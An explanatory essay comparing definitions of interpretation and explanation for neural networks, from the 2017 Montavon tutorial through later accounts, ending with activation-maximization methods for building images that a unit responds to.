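# Interpretation and explanation of neural networks: mapping representations into domains people understand

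## How a network represents things, and the 2017 definitions of interpretation and explanation

A neural network is a computer program that multiplies and adds numbers, most of which are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Neural networks can recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and hold conversations. Nobody can look inside one and see why it gave a particular answer, because what it has learned is stored as a large set of unlabelled numbers. Interpretation and explanation are two ways of addressing this problem. Roughly, to interpret a network is to translate something it represents numerically into a form people can understand, such as a picture or a sentence. To explain a decision is to identify the parts of one particular input that led to it.

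This distinction between the two terms comes from Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial that began as a conference session and appeared in a journal in 2018. They wanted to address the practical problem that a network can score well on a test either because it has learned the task or because it relies on an accidental pattern in the data, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The difference matters a great deal in medicine and self-driving cars.

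### Units, layers and activation vectors

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) is a teaching tool built around an image classifier small enough to view in full. The classifier sorts colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes, one of which is "lifeboat". Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture enters the network as 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The network outputs ten numbers, one per class, which add up to one, and the class with the highest number is its answer. Its accuracy is a modest 70.8%, but larger networks do the same sort of arithmetic.

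The smallest working part is a unit, also known as a neuron. It takes in numbers from the part of the network before it, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In symbols:

output = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the function. A common choice for σ keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit receives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and has weights 2, −1 and 1 and a bias of −0.6. The total is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.1, so the unit's output is 1.1. With a bias of −2, the total would be −0.3 and the output would be zero.

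In an image network, a unit usually has a small grid of weights that slides across the whole picture, using the same weights to compute a sum at each position. Its output is a map of numbers showing where in the picture the sum is high. Engineers also call such a unit a channel.

Units come in layers. Every unit in a layer takes its input from the layer before, and the last layer holds the ten class outputs. According to Wang and colleagues, early layers in networks of this type tend to pick up simple features such as edges, and later ones more complex features such as car headlights. The outputs of all the units in one layer for a given photograph form that layer's activation vector, or internal representation, for that photograph. A different photograph gives a different vector, while the weights stay the same.

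A list of numbers is a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed list with as many entries as the activation vector. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives how far the vector extends along that direction. A single unit corresponds to the direction with a one in that unit's place and zeros everywhere else.

A single unit often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Many researchers therefore look for concepts along directions that involve many units at once. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a toy example of how this could work. If a network encodes "dogs" as [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" as [0.6, 1.8], then it encodes "dogs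 jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Real networks only sometimes behave this neatly. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation and list a fair number of counterexamples.

### Why the numbers carry no labels

Training starts from weights that are more or less random. The computer runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the ten outputs with the correct label, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times with more photographs.

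This procedure does not require a unit in the middle of the network to stand for anything a person would recognise. The ten outputs have names only because the people who assembled the photographs supplied them. Training produces parts that work, but no description of what each one does. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an aeroplane, whose engineers knew what the wings and the wheels were for before they built them.

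A network's vectors can be orderly even when they look like noise. McCoy and colleagues print the vector for one sentence next to the sort of tree diagram a linguist would draw for it. The tree is easy to follow, but the vector is a block of about fifty decimals that starts 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763, and a reader learns nothing by looking at it. They also show how an orderly code can end up looking like that. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, a pair of letters can be written as two numbers, so that CA is [3, 1] and AC is [1, 3]. This code is easy to read, but replacing every [x, y] with [x + 2y, 3x − y] turns CA into [5, 8] and AC into [7, 0], which look like noise. All the information is still there. Adding the first number to twice the second and dividing by seven gives back the number for the first letter. This is a weighted sum, which is what units compute, so the next layer can use the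 mixed code even though people can't easily read it.

How much of this mixing is possible depends on the layer. Where a function like σ acts on each unit separately, mixing the units would change the result, so individual units keep some special status. Barez and colleagues point out that no such function acts on the main channel of a modern language model, the running total to which each layer adds its output. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry in the list to mean something by itself.

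### The two definitions

Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a class that a network predicts, "into a domain that the human can make sense of". Their examples of suitable domains are images (arrays of pixels), which a person can look at, and texts (sequences of words), which a person can read. Their counterexamples are abstract vector spaces, such as word embeddings, where each word is a list of numbers, and data made of undocumented features, such as sequences of unknown words or symbols. Such a sequence looks like text, but it is unsuitable because the reader doesn't know what the symbols mean.

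In the second 2017 definition, an explanation is "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to a decision on one given example. The paper's example is a photograph that a network classifies as "boat". The explanation is a heatmap, a copy of the photograph with the pixels that counted most towards "boat" in red. An explanation can also be coarser and mark whole regions, or finer and separate the colours within each pixel. For a text, it can be a set of highlighted words.

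In the small classifier, the output unit for "lifeboat" already has a name, but we learn little from the name about what the network treats as a lifeboat. It might be responding to the shape of the hull, orange paint, or just a lot of water. An interpretation would be a prototype, a picture that represents whatever drives that output up. A computer can make one by searching for the input with the highest "lifeboat" score, without using any particular photograph. An explanation starts from one photograph that the network has classified as a lifeboat and marks the pixels responsible in red. If the red patches all lie on the sea, the network may have given the right answer for a bad reason.

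The prototype would not have helped much with that photograph. Three years later, the same group made this point in a longer review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020). The review notes that a prototype tells people little about which features counted for or against the decision on a given input, especially one that was borderline for the network.

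The second definition depends on the first. Explanations consist of features "of the interpretable domain", so they can't be stated without a domain that people understand. This is easy to overlook with photographs, since the network's input is already a picture. It is clearer in Samek and colleagues' example of a network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. For one sample the network predicted low strength, and the explanation was that the sample contained little cement and was younger than average, while a large amount of blast furnace slag partly made up for it. Everyone knows what cement and age are, but blast furnace slag may mean nothing to anyone but a specialist. Samek and colleagues concede that their methods assume a reader who understands the features, so whether a list of features counts as an explanation depends on who is reading it.

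The dependence is on the domain only. Nobody has to produce a prototype of "lifeboat" before making a heatmap of one.

A more awkward difference is that only the second definition includes a condition of truth, which is that the features must really have contributed. The first asks for a mapping into something people can understand, without specifying that the mapping must be right. Taken literally, it would accept a stock photograph of a lifeboat as an interpretation of the class "lifeboat", whatever the network had learned. Montavon and colleagues clearly didn't intend this. They call for prototypes that are representative of the learned concept, and they warn that too strong a preference for realistic pictures can hide a network's failures. But they put the requirement that prototypes be representative in their advice on methods, not in the definition. Readability is how easily a person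 can understand the result of a mapping, and faithfulness is how accurately the result reflects what the network represents or computes. The first definition guarantees some readability but does not guarantee any faithfulness.

### From a prototype to a single photograph

Montavon and colleagues introduce explanation as a response to a limit of interpretation. A single prototype cannot represent a class that covers several quite different kinds of input. A lifeboat on the open sea and one hanging from the side of a ship, for example, have little in common at the pixel level. One remedy is to make several prototypes. Another is to look only at the neighbourhood of an input of interest rather than the whole class, as a doctor might care about one stage of a disease or one patient.

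To do the latter, they tie the search to a reference input x₀, say one photograph of a lifeboat. The computer still looks for the picture x with the highest class score, but now it pays a penalty for moving away from the photograph:

maximise log p(lifeboat | x) − η‖x − x₀‖²

The first term is the logarithm of the network's "lifeboat" output. The second is the squared distance between the picture and the photograph, and η sets how heavily that distance counts. With η at zero, the result is an ordinary prototype. As η grows, the prototype moves closer to the photograph until it is the photograph, which makes it useless because it returns only the input. Asking for a good prototype then no longer makes sense, and the question becomes which features of this photograph make it representative of the class. The paper's second definition is about answers to that question.

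The change of question is less abrupt than it sounds, as a line of calculus omitted from the paper shows. At the best x the two terms must balance, which gives x − x₀ = g/(2η), where g lists how strongly the log score would respond to a small change in each pixel. When η is large, the difference between prototype and photograph is tiny but keeps its pattern. Scaled up, it shows, pixel by pixel, where a change would raise the "lifeboat" score, which is close to the simplest sort of heatmap.

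### From output classes to internal states

The 2017 paper limits its scope in two ways. The concept to be interpreted is usually an output of the network, a unit in the top layer that stands for a class. Montavon and colleagues also say that by "understanding" they mean a functional understanding, an account of the network's outward behavior rather than its inner workings or internal representations. But their first definition gives a predicted class only as an example of an abstract concept, so it could also apply to a unit from the middle of the network or a whole activation vector.

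*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) quoted both definitions but cautioned that the field had no agreed definition of either term. Researchers were studying the inside of networks before these definitions appeared. As Barez and colleagues recount, Zeiler and Fergus visualised in 2014 what the internal layers of an image network responded to, and by 2016 others had found single units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. The 2017 paper concentrates on outputs, but one of its authors, Samek, also co-authored SemanticLens, the 2025 system behind the aeroplane comparison, which deals with individual internal units. For each unit, Dreyer and colleagues collect the roughly thirty images that make its output highest and crop them to the relevant part. They then run the crops through CLIP, a separate network that places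 pictures and texts in one common vector space, and average the results. The average gives the unit a position in that space, so a user can type in a phrase and find the units closest to it.

Strictly by the 2017 paper's definition, this should not count as an interpretation, because an abstract vector space is one of the paper's two examples of a domain people can't interpret. But the text search lets people look only at the words and pictures attached to the vectors, so counting it seems a reasonable extension of the definition. It does add a second network, and nobody has written down how that network measures similarity either.

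*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained at the AI company Anthropic to turn a single whole activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English. The paper and Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both call these paragraphs explanations. By the 2017 definitions they are interpretations, because they translate an abstract quantity into text and don't list the features of an input that led to a decision. But each one concerns a single moment in the processing of a single input, so the old pairing of interpretation with the general case and explanation with the particular one no longer holds.

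The vocabulary has changed elsewhere too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "explanation", "concept" and "description" interchangeably for a text about a unit. A good one identifies which inputs produce a high output from that unit and which don't. Such a text is also an interpretation in the older sense.

By 2026, the broader word "interpretability" mostly refers to what the 2017 definitions set aside. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes its aim as explaining what an internal state means in a way that someone can verify. The paper adds that, for most of the field's short history, verifying has meant changing the state inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for the whole effort to understand what networks learn and why they behave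 as they do. Their survey mainly covers the mechanistic branch, where they require work to deal with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A heatmap like the one for "boat" meets neither requirement by itself. They classify it as input attribution, which shows which inputs matter but not how the network uses them.

This newer usage is no more settled than the old one. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the mechanistic branch still have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many instead assume informally that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables, and that the whole computation is an algorithm people can at least partly describe.

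That last assumption is the weakest part of the 2017 definition. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and they include concepts that people have no words for. A network could use such a concept for every photograph it classifies. To interpret the concept in the 2017 sense, someone would first have to find a domain in which it made sense to a person, and such a domain may not be readily available.

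## Other ways of distinguishing interpretation from explanation

Under the 2017 definitions, a prototype of the class "lifeboat" is an interpretation, and a heatmap over one photograph the network has labelled "lifeboat" is an explanation. Other authors distinguish the two words differently, and one group puts them in the opposite order. The small ten-class image classifier from the previous section is convenient for comparing these accounts, because the network, the prototype and the heatmap stay the same while the names for them change.

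### Transparent models and after-the-fact accounts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton found two competing ideas behind it. One is transparency, which concerns how a model works. The other is post-hoc interpretation, which covers any useful information people get from a trained model, whether or not it shows how the model works.

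Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

The lifeboat classifier fails at every level. It receives a photograph as 12,288 numbers, and a person who spent ten seconds multiplying each number by a single weight would need 34 hours. The units in the middle have no labels, and nobody can guarantee in advance what training will produce. Researchers still use this scheme, but they don't always use its terms in the same sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the mathematics that leads from input to output.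 The classifier would pass under that wording, since anyone can inspect all of its arithmetic.

The prototype and the heatmap are both post-hoc in Lipton's scheme, so the 2017 distinction falls entirely inside one of the scheme's two categories. Lipton uses "post-hoc interpretation" and "post-hoc explanation" more or less interchangeably, and argues that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in the post-hoc sense, because people justify their decisions without knowing how their brains produced them. But people also give false justifications. Admissions officers have credited applicants with "leadership" or "originality" when, according to journalists and social scientists, the real basis was often race or gender. Lipton warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience could produce similarly plausible but misleading accounts.

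In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) bases a recommendation on a similar distinction. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it. An explanation, as the word is now most often used, is a second model that imitates a black box. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, and the list is interpretable, so it needs no second model to explain it.

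On this usage, nobody can interpret the lifeboat classifier after training, because interpretability comes from how a model is built. The heatmap is an explanation, but a poor one. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The lifeboat heatmap, with the hull in red, might likewise look much the same for a class the network had rejected.

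Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model, and we wouldn't need the black box. This is a good argument against imitation models that people present as complete. It seems weaker against a heatmap, which leaves out nearly all of the calculation but isn't false just because of that.

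Another of Rudin's examples raises a more serious problem. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that based its predictions on race could match such a model's predictions fairly well, but it would give a false account of how that model works.

The advice to build an interpretable model instead has limits. Rudin's evidence that such models are as accurate as opaque ones comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, such as ages and prior arrests, and Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) has since described language models with an interpretable structure that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. These results can help someone decide what to build, but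 they don't help anyone who already has an opaque classifier and wants to know what it learned.

### Processing and representation

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, come closest to the 2017 division, though they call both halves "explanation". An explanation of processing is an answer to "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains. They compare the first to a trace of a running program and the second to a description of the program's data structures. The lifeboat heatmap explains processing. A picture of what increases a unit's output explains representation, as does a test of whether a whole layer's activation vectors are useful for some other task.

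"Interpretability" then becomes one of two scores for an explanation. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary that is meaningful to them. It is complete if it describes the system accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets people predict the system's behavior in more situations. Improving one score tends to worsen the other. A printout of every weight in the lifeboat classifier would be perfectly complete but almost useless, while "it looks for boats" is easy to understand but lets people predict very little.

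Gilpin and colleagues want methods that let a reader trade simplicity for more detail. Otherwise, they warn, researchers who rely on people's ratings will favour simple descriptions and build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. They consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust if the users can't understand its limitations.

### Explanation first, interpretation second

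In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) build their account on the idea that if a printout of all the weights is a complete explanation, then every neural network already has one. They argue that machine learning researchers have reinvented a notion of explanation that philosophers of science had been refining since the 1940s. In that tradition, an explanation has a thing to be explained, material that explains it, and a process that connects the two.

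They take four standard models of explanation and claim that all of them fit neural networks. Their own example is a medical system that grades the density of breast tissue, but the lifeboat classifier works as well:

- In a deductive explanation, the conclusion follows logically from laws and observations. Here the material is every weight, the 12,288 numbers in the photograph, and the rule that the highest output wins. "Lifeboat" follows by arithmetic.
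- In a statistical explanation, the material makes the conclusion probable. Facts about the training procedure and the training photographs could explain why the classifier is right about 70% of the time.
- A causal explanation follows the signals from unit to unit until they produce the output.
- A mechanistic explanation lists the parts, such as units and layers, and what each of them does between input and output.

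Next they argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. Suppose a conclusion x follows from laws L and observations E. If we replace L with a longer list of more detailed laws, L₁ to Lₙ, which together imply L, then x still follows, so the longer version is still an explanation. They make parallel arguments for the other three models. Complexity can prevent understanding, though, because understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation, so an engineer may understand an account of a network that a radiologist doesn't.

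Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". It starts with one explanation and produces another, and they classify the ways of doing this by three contrasts.

An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation and partial if it leaves some part unchanged. Suppose the arithmetic for our photograph ends with "output number 4 is the highest". Replacing "output number 4" with "lifeboat" and naming the other variables throughout gives a total interpretation. An interpretation is partial if it keeps the conclusion "the network answered lifeboat" and changes only the premises, from a list of weights to a few pixels. It is also partial if it keeps the premises and the conclusion but finds a shorter deduction between them.

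An explanation is local relative to a more global one if it covers a subset of what the other explains. In the paper's example, a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |x|. The simpler rule "output x" is enough to explain its outputs for positive inputs. Similarly, one can explain the classifier's answer to a single photograph instead of its answers to all photographs.

An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close to those of f, for instance by keeping the average of (f(x) − g(x))² small. A weighted sum of pixels may be close enough for photographs very similar to ours, though not for photographs in general. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure and changes only the form, like a translation into a more familiar language. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no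 questions, can approximate a network as closely as one likes. Erasmus and colleagues say that, at the limit, approximation turns into something like isomorphism. But useful networks tend to produce very large trees, and the understanding gained from simplification disappears as the accuracy rises.

Erasmus and colleagues reverse the order of the 2017 definitions, in which the domain people understand has to come first. They start with the explanation, in the form of weights and arithmetic, and use interpretation to make it readable. The lifeboat heatmap, which Montavon and colleagues call an explanation, is therefore a local and approximative interpretation under their definitions.

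The prototype fits Erasmus and colleagues' definition less well, because the definition requires an interpretation to produce an explanation. They count pictures of what a feature detector responds to as interpretations, but it isn't obvious what a picture of a lifeboat explains on its own. Perhaps it explains, very roughly, why the "lifeboat" output is high for some pictures and low for others.

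### Does complexity never defeat explanation?

The argument about laws is logically sound. Adding premises to a valid deduction never makes it invalid, and a network that always gives the same output for the same input is ideally suited to deduction.

The statistical version is shakier, because two things Erasmus and colleagues say about it are hard to reconcile. They first say that a genetic mutation explains a patient's breast cancer because it raises the probability of the disease, and that it couldn't explain the cancer if the probability were lower. Later they say that further facts may lower the probability of the thing explained, and that this makes the explanation less successful but still an explanation.

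They also consider an objection from pragmatic accounts of explanation, on which an explanation succeeds only if it gives its audience understanding. On this view, a printout of the weights explains nothing to anybody. They reply that understanding a thing requires having an explanation of it, but having an explanation doesn't require understanding it. Students, for example, can often repeat an explanation before they grasp it. This reply asserts that there can be explanation without understanding, but doesn't prove it. The claim that understanding requires an explanation leaves open whether every explanation must be understood, so a pragmatist can accept that claim and keep the objection.

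My main concern is that the thesis achieves little, because explanations in this sense are easy to produce.

 

Someone who asks why the network labeled the photograph "lifeboat" usually wants to know whether the hull or the water made the difference. The full list of weights implies the label but doesn't show which one did. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an irrelevant premise, such as a remark that the salt in a chemistry experiment was under a spell, makes an explanation worse, but they still count it as an explanation. On their account, then, every network is explainable, and the whole difficulty is making the explanation understandable, which they say was the problem all along.

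### Explanations that are already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that although we know a network's weights and arithmetic perfectly, this knowledge isn't the explanation we want. We understand each part but not the system. The quantities that matter in its computation are generally not single units or weights, so researchers have to propose what they are and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

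They claim that a network that has learned a general method, rather than memorised its examples, contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation. It consists of the representations the network has learned and the computations it performs on them, and the researcher's job is to extract it. For the lifeboat classifier, the ur-explanation might be that some layer detects whether there is a hull and whether there is water, and a later layer combines the two. On this view, interpretation and explanation are hardly separate, because interpreting the classifier means finding the explanation it contains.

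Because there is something to find, a proposed explanation can be right or wrong about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways of being right:

- An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network.
- It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's actual activations there.

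The race-based imitation of a rearrest model could do well on the first test and would fail the second.

They also adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. For a pattern in the lifeboat classifier to represent orange paint, it must carry information about orange paint that a simple program could read off. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. And the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that copying it from the network's processing of a photograph with orange paint into its processing of one without makes the network more likely to respond as if the paint were there.

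This standard is much more demanding than anything in the 2017 definitions, but a complete copy of the network would meet it by matching every activation exactly, and would explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that explanations also compress in a way that helps people understand, since a zip file is compact but doesn't make its contents easier to understand. This makes the audience relevant again, and they say that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader starts with and what the reader wants to do with it. They only conjecture that people could understand most of what matters in such networks.

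A second difficulty is that a sentence like "this layer detects a hull" doesn't predict a particular number. To compare it with an activation, someone first has to translate it by saying which activations count as "hull".

### Interpretation as a translation that preserves inferences

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make translation the centre of their definition. Let m be the network's function, h the reasoning of a particular person, and τ a translation from the network's variables into that person's terms. The network is interpretable for that person if, for every input x,

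τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left side, the network computes its answer, which is then translated. On the right side, the input is translated and the person works out the answer from it. The condition is that the two answers are always the same.

Their example has two input variables and one output, with three objects:

| X₁, translated as "one" | X₂, translated as "red" | Y, translated as "even" |
|---|---|---|
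| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the network turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates as "even: yes". The other route first translates (0, 0) as "one: no, red: no". The objects here are zeros and ones, so a person concludes that this object is a zero, and therefore even. The two routes agree on this row and on the other two. If the translation had used "one: yes" for both values of X₁, the person could no longer tell the rows apart and the condition would fail.

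An interpretation of the lifeboat classifier would translate photographs into terms such as "orange hull" and "open water" that let a person predict the network's answer. If this works only for some photographs, the network is partly interpretable. In an explanation, a person selects the part of the input-output table that fits the features they have observed and reads the answer from it.

Nobody can check the condition directly for real images, because there are too many possible inputs. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The paper wrongly says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰, but it is still far too many to check. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose compressing the input into a small number of concepts that contain everything relevant to the answer, and checking the condition on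 those.

Even a perfect score would not guarantee that the words are right. The paper shows this with a translation that swaps "zero" and "one" and still passes. Similarly, suppose the network answers "lifeboat" exactly when two internal quantities are both high, and one tracks orange paint while the other tracks water. Someone who swaps the two labels will still predict every answer correctly, because "orange and water" is the same rule as "water and orange". They would have to compare the labels with photographs to find the mistake.

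A few months later, several of the same researchers concluded that being able to predict a model's output is essential "but not enough" (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*). They add three conditions. The model should keep only the input information that the task needs, its variables should mean the same thing in the model as they do to the user, and its form should be one the user can reason about, such as a linear model for a user who can only think in linear terms.

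### Whether to define interpretability at all

The philosopher Krishnan argued in 2019 that defining interpretability is the wrong goal. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise the view, the search for definitions makes greater transparency look like the only solution to the problems of opaque networks, when there are others. For instance, if the worry is that the lifeboat classifier relies on water, one could test it on photographs of lifeboats in a car park and of empty sea without defining "interpretation".

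Erasmus and colleagues find this compelling but reply that it doesn't follow that we should stop defining the term, especially while people keep confusing it with explanation and understanding. Their reply seems right, though Krishnan's advice may be better if all we want is a reliable classifier. But once somebody claims to have interpreted a network, we need to know what would make the claim true. Lipton had already suggested a workable rule for this. Any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and anyone proposing a post-hoc method should state a clear objective and give evidence that the method meets it.

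### Three questions that the 2017 definition leaves open

The 2017 definition refers to a domain that "the human" can make sense of, without specifying which human. Nearly every later account makes understandability depend on the reader. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues first require a description of the target, which may be an expert, a group, an idealised user or another AI system. Different assumptions about the target lead to different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates lead to different geometries. They also point out that a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined but too long for any human to process.

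Montavon and colleagues counted images as a suitable domain in 2017 because people can look at them, but people can see an image without understanding it. An adversarial change to a photograph can be too slight for anyone to notice and still make a network misclassify it, and Gilpin and colleagues also cite inputs that networks assign to a category they don't resemble at all. Suppose someone changes a photograph of a dog until the classifier answers "lifeboat", then enlarges the difference between the two versions and prints it. The print shows exactly what changed the network's answer, but it may look like static. Montavon and colleagues excluded text made of unknown words but didn't make the matching exception for pictures with unknown contents. A stricter test would require that a viewer can infer something about the network from the picture, which is roughly what *Foundations of Interpretable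 Models* demands.

The 2017 definition of interpretation doesn't require the mapping to be true of the network, and the rival accounts show that "true" could mean at least two things. A mapping might have to predict the network's outputs, or it might have to describe the steps that produce them. Rudin's race-based imitation and the swapped labels both show that an account can predict the outputs correctly while misdescribing those steps. The second requirement is stronger but much harder to check, because it takes access to the network's activations and an agreed way of matching them to words or pictures. Which requirement a method should meet depends on its use. Predicting outputs may be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate the classifier's answers on ordinary photographs, but it gives little assurance that the predictions will hold when the photographs change.

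## Synthetic images that show what a unit responds to

Researchers usually make a prototype, such as the lifeboat picture in the last two sections, by activation maximization. A computer keeps the network's weights fixed and changes a picture in small steps to make the output of a chosen unit as high as possible. The result is also called a feature visualization. The idea goes back to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers showed people many pictures, recorded how single neurons responded to each, and found neurons that fire for Halle Berry or Bill Clinton. With an artificial network, a computer can build a picture that strongly activates a unit, so researchers don't have to find one by showing it many pictures.

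### Climbing the gradient of a score

The search starts from random noise. The computer feeds the noise to the network, reads the unit's output a(x), and uses backpropagation to work out how that output would respond to a small change in each pixel. This list of responses is the gradient. The computer then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

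Here η sets the size of each step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the procedure is much like ordinary training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. The procedure ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, though very different images may activate the unit more strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the article that made the method popular.

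The score being maximized can belong to a class or to a unit in the middle of the network. For classes, Olah and colleagues preferred to maximize the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Maximizing the probability gave them worse images, perhaps because the easiest way to raise the probability of "lifeboat" is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

Building an image can separate what causes a high output from what merely accompanies the cause, as Olah and colleagues point out. Searching a collection of photographs for the ones with the highest score would be simpler, but nearly every photograph of a lifeboat contains water, so the search will return water whether or not it contributes to the unit's output. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) adds the practical reason that the photographs used in training may not be available.

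A case with two pixels shows the arithmetic. Suppose the score is w·x, with weights w = (2, −1). The gradient is w everywhere, so the climb never ends and the pixel values grow without limit. To stop this, we can subtract a penalty for large values:

maximise w·x − λ‖x‖²

The gradient is now w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the prototype is (2, −1). If the starting noise is (0.2, 0.4) and the step size is 0.5, the first step leads to (1.1, −0.3), the second to (1.55, −0.65), and each further step halves the remaining distance. This is the best case for activation maximization, because the prototype is a copy of the weights and so shows exactly what the unit computes. A larger λ would shrink the prototype but keep its proportions.

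### Three objectives from the 2017 tutorial

Real networks are not linear, and the form of the penalty then matters a great deal. Montavon and colleagues set out three objectives. The simplest uses the same penalty as the two-pixel case:

maximise log p(lifeboat | x) − λ‖x‖²

This favours pixel values close to zero. For photographs, it produces mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. These images activate the network strongly, but many look unnatural.

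The second objective replaces the penalty with a model of how probable each input is, which the tutorial calls an expert:

maximise log p(lifeboat | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | lifeboat) plus a constant. The prototype is therefore the most likely picture of a lifeboat, to the extent that the classifier and the expert are accurate.

The third objective uses a generator, a second network g that turns a short code z into a realistic image. The computer searches over codes instead of pixels:

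maximise log p(lifeboat | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

The prototype is the image g(z) that the generator produces from the best code z. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs* proposed this approach in 2016. The penalty favours codes that the generator would often receive, though Montavon and colleagues caution that a probable code doesn't always produce a probable image.

They compared versions of all three on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the expert and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits, so the network's confidence didn't help in choosing among the three.

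According to the tutorial, the choice of expert depends on the purpose. A weak expert that simply favours natural colours may be enough for checking a network for faults, since a strong one can hide them. For someone who already trusts the network and wants to learn about the class, a weak expert is the greater risk, because the search may settle on images far from any real data. This advice can be hard to apply, because people often look at these images when they don't know whether to trust the network.

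### What the prior adds to the picture

Without restrictions, the climb produces noise and fine repeating patterns. Olah and colleagues call the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion" and relate it to the adversarial changes mentioned in the previous section. They suspect it occurs partly because many networks skip or pool pixels between layers, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

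Researchers therefore restrict the search with a prior, meaning any built-in preference for some images over others. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages genuine edges. They can also shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *SALVE* (2025) still combines these methods, but applies them to directions in activation space instead of single units. It finds the directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Using a generator or another learned model of real images as the prior gives the most photographic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear what came from the network being studied and what from the prior.

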